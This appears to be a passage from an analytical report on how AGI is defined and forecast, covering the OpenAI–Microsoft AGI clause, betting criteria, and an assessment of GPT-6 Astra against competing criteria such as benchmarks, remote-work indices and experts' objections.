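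The choice of respondents made less difference in the institute's survey, where experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were only three years apart on the same definition. It may explain more of the difference between surveys. High-level machine intelligence seems harder to achieve than the institute's AGI, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. But its median forecast is three years earlier than that of the institute's experts, so the respondents, the wording or the form of the question must have affected the forecasts more than the definition did.

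A median date that assumes AGI will arrive by 2100 also makes AGI seem closer than the forecaster thinks if it is reported without that assumption. The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. A forecaster who shared that view, and whose median date was 2050 if it proved right, would give AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, half of 80, and would reach even odds only some years later.

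### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a licence to use OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI. OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had arrived. The loose definition in OpenAI's charter left the board a lot of discretion, and OpenAI had a financial interest in the decision.

In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have reached AGI when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Profits are far easier to verify than intelligence, but a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow system that designs drugs, or build a general system and lose money because competitors offer the same thing for less.

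In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, so an early declaration would no longer end those rights. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. A panel is less subject to OpenAI's interests than OpenAI's own board, but the announcement included no public definition of AGI for the panel to apply.

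The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, so the largest payment that had depended on the panel's verdict no longer does. Both companies apparently found it safer to use a date and a sum of money, because lawyers can write those into a contract without deciding what intelligence is.

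### Fixed conditions and judges

Forecasters and bettors can't avoid the problem this way, because AGI is what they want to predict. The more precise their conditions are, the more likely they are to fail because a prize disappears, an exam leaks into training data or a company prepares for the test. Judges can ignore such accidents, but then everyone has to guess how they will rule. One bettor on Manifold rejected a market that depended on agreement among "industry experts", on the grounds that those experts are biased. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains instead that prediction markets constantly catch people out on the exact wording of the criteria.

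Someone also has to decide whether a system must have done a task or only be able to do it. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster grades her own predictions with help from two AI models, Sol and Fable. She had predicted that AI could make a game from a single paragraph of instructions. The models thought this had probably happened, because people were already selling games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. She suspected that most of those games had taken more human work than one paragraph, but thought a good harness could probably meet her strict criteria. Her prediction was therefore probably right if AI only had to be able to make such a game, but may have been wrong if someone had to have made one that way.

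Marcus and Brundage's bet depends on what AI could feasibly do, so their judges may have to rule on work that nobody has tried to do with it. Metaculus mainly relies on demonstrations, so a question can stay open long after a system could have passed. Judges could publish trial verdicts on existing systems before anyone places a bet. Bettors would then know how the judges interpret "reliably" or "bug-free", and could correct the wording before either side knows whom the change would help.

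## One model judged by rival criteria

GPT-6 Astra ("Astra" below), which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the best model for comparing the criteria because Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang made their claims about it and other researchers answered them. It is no longer the strongest AI system. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models by their combined results on several benchmarks, gave a score of 58 to Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 to Astra. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and on 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it calls its model for "your hardest projects" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

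### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Earlier in 2026, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" when asked about AGI, according to R&D World. He expected it within a couple of years and thought it would still be uneven, but that even its worst performance would be good enough for almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. This standard is demanding because a brilliant result on one task can't make up for a bad failure on another.

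At the briefing for Astra's launch, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also thought people might eventually date AGI's creation to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that he ended the session with those words. He was more definite in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there."

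Brockman did not say which standard Astra had met, but he stressed its ability to operate a computer, which fits his earlier standard. OpenAI's figure of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 is impressive, but an average can't show how bad the worst results are. If he still holds that standard, he would need to show that Astra rarely fails badly at ordinary computer tasks.

Before Astra existed, Huang had said that AGI had been achieved. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an AI agent would qualify as AGI if it created an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars, even if the app then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

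An agent could meet Huang's standard through luck. If a million agents each released one app with a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a hit, about ten of the apps would be hits. The standard also doesn't test whether the agent could do any other kind of work. If AGI already existed by this standard in the spring, it can't have arrived with Astra in September, so Huang must have been using a different standard by then or repeating his earlier claim about a new model.

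Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, since Brockman is OpenAI's president and Nvidia is a major partner. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, examined the two claims in a report dated 10 September. It found that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and compared Astra's published results with many of the tests researchers have proposed.

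The proposals vary widely, and include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, video games, self-driving cars, robot scientists and the Coffee Test associated with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. AGI Society found results for Astra in reasoning, computer use, web browsing, programming, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but found that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

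For some tests, the evidence comes from earlier models. The society's table lists "Prior GPT evidence" for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. It is reasonable to assume that a new model can do arithmetic if its predecessor could. The same kind of assumption is less safe for the imitation game, because GPT-4.5 did well only when instructed to play a particular kind of person, and a company may train a later model to admit that it is an AI.

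Newer models can also get worse at some things. OpenAI said Astra understood what users wanted substantially better than earlier models did. But thezvi complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, though he thinks most other feedback was negative too. It is still a good reason to test each model separately.

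The society gives a related warning about the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can develop an infinite speed. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution.

According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped turn it into a form that a computer can check. The society points out that abilities demonstrated by several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. The proof is evidence that OpenAI has a model capable of producing it, but not that Astra could have done so.

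If the proof survives independent scrutiny, it is still relevant to a claim about what OpenAI can build. Astra's part in it is evidence of skill in formal mathematics. But combining the best results of several models to show that one of them is general is the same mistake as joining an exam program to an Atari program.

### What other people said

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age that he would "be amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was confident that researchers would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His criterion is close to Chollet's suggestion that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

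Walsh's challenge is easy to test, and it contradicts Brockman's earlier standard if the trivial things include computer tasks. It is less clear whether failing at physical tasks would count. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Astra scored 29.8 per cent on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, while an eight-year-old can put laundry in a washing machine. But Walsh was talking about cognitive capabilities, and poor control of a robot's hand may not be a cognitive failure.

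Gary Marcus answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, so his criterion requires several kinds of long and creative work. There is no public record of Astra doing as many as eight of the ten, though almost no person could do that many either.

Ben Goertzel tells Musser that Astra works faster than he does but hasn't done anything for him that he couldn't have done himself. He values the speed but thinks the system lacks a creative spark, so his criterion includes originality. Under a criterion that requires only human-level competence, the same remark would be praise, because a machine that could do whatever an experienced AI researcher can do would easily qualify.

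Joscha Bach's criterion is efficiency. He objects to systems that need to read the whole internet and use vast computing power for even the simplest query. A high score can't answer this objection, which is about the resources the system needed to achieve it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas disagrees with Brockman for the opposite reason. He thinks language models became general years ago, which would make Astra a better AGI rather than the first one.

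Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra is AGI. Her reason is that no definition or measure is stable enough to support the judgement. This is a good reason to reject Brockman's confidence, but without a stable definition or measure, nobody can confidently deny that Astra is AGI either.

She also criticises the definition in OpenAI's charter for treating economic value as the threshold for intelligence, since markets may put a low price on care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. She objects to the charter's criterion as a definition of intelligence, but an employer could still use it to ask which work a machine can take over.

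### How Astra does at real work

Astra performs well in many fields, but better in some than in others. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Astra scored 166 overall, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1. Its mathematics score of 170 was a record, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

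Work that a client has to accept is harder for Astra. Anthropic reports that it scored 20.8 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which would be about 50 of the 240 freelance projects. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so a figure from the index's own researchers would be more convincing. But Anthropic reports only 41.3 per cent for its own newer model, Fable 5.2, and Astra would still fail most of the projects even if its true score were twice the published one.

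Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work. Its researcher Anson Ho earlier tried to get AI to do his tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger set of tasks that the organisation does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to people.

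Astra and Fable 5.1 did best, with an average of 65 per cent. The score gives partial credit. If a research plan meets two thirds of the requirements, a colleague still has to find and fix the other third, which may take longer than writing the plan.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for an employee. If Astra's successor fell short, Astra probably would too. Epoch is one research organisation with unusual work, so the result is weak evidence of how Astra would do in a law firm or an accounts department. But it shows that a model can lead on general benchmarks and still fall short of the standard for a particular office job.

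Some of Astra's results at computer work are better. OpenAI reports that Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in timing simulations on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7 per cent. A skilled person needs about 96 minutes for the median task, so Astra is fast enough to meet most reasonable speed requirements for this work.

### Five criteria applied to Astra

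The table uses one version of each criterion. For the short list, that version requires tool use, speed and software built on the system's own initiative.

| Criterion | What it requires | What is known about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ability list | choosing tools, answering quickly and creating software on its own initiative | operates ordinary software and works faster than people on many computer tasks, but people set the tasks | tool use and speed largely met; initiative untested by these benchmarks |
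| Ten-component score | full marks on every component of a well-educated adult's abilities | the project page lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5; memory between sessions is a likely weakness | probably unmet |
| Broad expert competence | strong performance in several expert fields | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and high scores in programming and science | met |
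| Nearly all remote work | expert performance of the vast majority of non-physical work, including long projects | 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic, and 65% on Epoch's tasks, according to Hong and colleagues | unmet |
| Efficient learning of new tasks | learning unfamiliar tasks from little experience | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | met in short games; untested over months |

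The verdict on the ten components is an inference. If Astra, like most language models, stopped learning when its training ended, it would probably get no credit for long-term memory storage, and perfect scores on the other nine would bring its total only to 90.

"Met" in the third row relies on Chen and colleagues' version of the criterion. Astra may also reach Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI", but these results cover only a small, unrepresentative part of that level's tasks. The freelance results are evidence that Astra doesn't meet the stricter definition in OpenAI's charter.

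The last row has the most surprising result for people who thought language models couldn't learn new tasks. But Astra's score in the Standard harness varied greatly with reasoning effort. ARC Prize reports that it scored 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, 17.5 per cent at low effort and 35.2 per cent with no reasoning effort. Someone who requires learning to be reliable as well as efficient would want to know why the score was lower at low effort than with no reasoning.

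### Disagreements that would survive the facts

If researchers recorded everything Astra did for a year and everyone accepted the record, some of these disputes would end. Walsh and Brockman could see whether Astra still failed at things an eight-year-old can do on a computer. Marcus could check his prediction that it would have trouble with open-ended tasks, and an employer could count the projects a person had to rescue.

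Agüera y Arcas and Brockman would give different dates for the arrival of AGI, because Agüera y Arcas counts GPT-4's broad but unreliable abilities as general intelligence, while Brockman waited for better performance.

The record wouldn't settle how to count Astra's memory either. People disagree about whether the software that preserves Astra's reasoning is part of the system or outside help, but nobody disputes the two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

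Bach's objection depends on what counts as experience. Suppose a person and a model both reach a skill of 80 points in a new game after 10 units of practice (the units are invented). If we count only the practice, each has an efficiency of 8. If we also count 10 units of earlier experience for the person and 10,000 for the model, the person's efficiency is 4 and the model's is about 0.008. Both calculations use the same facts, and a complete list of Astra's training data wouldn't settle which one to use.

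Goertzel could also watch Astra produce a new proof and deny that the proof was creative, while someone else called it creative because no person had thought of it before. They might narrow the dispute by agreeing in advance on what kind of work would count as creative. Rebecca Johnson's objection to the charter would be harder to resolve this way. Astra would meet the charter's threshold if it outperformed people at 60 per cent of all work, measured by wages, even if it gave poor care and bad moral advice. Johnson could accept the measurements and still reject wages as a measure of intelligence.
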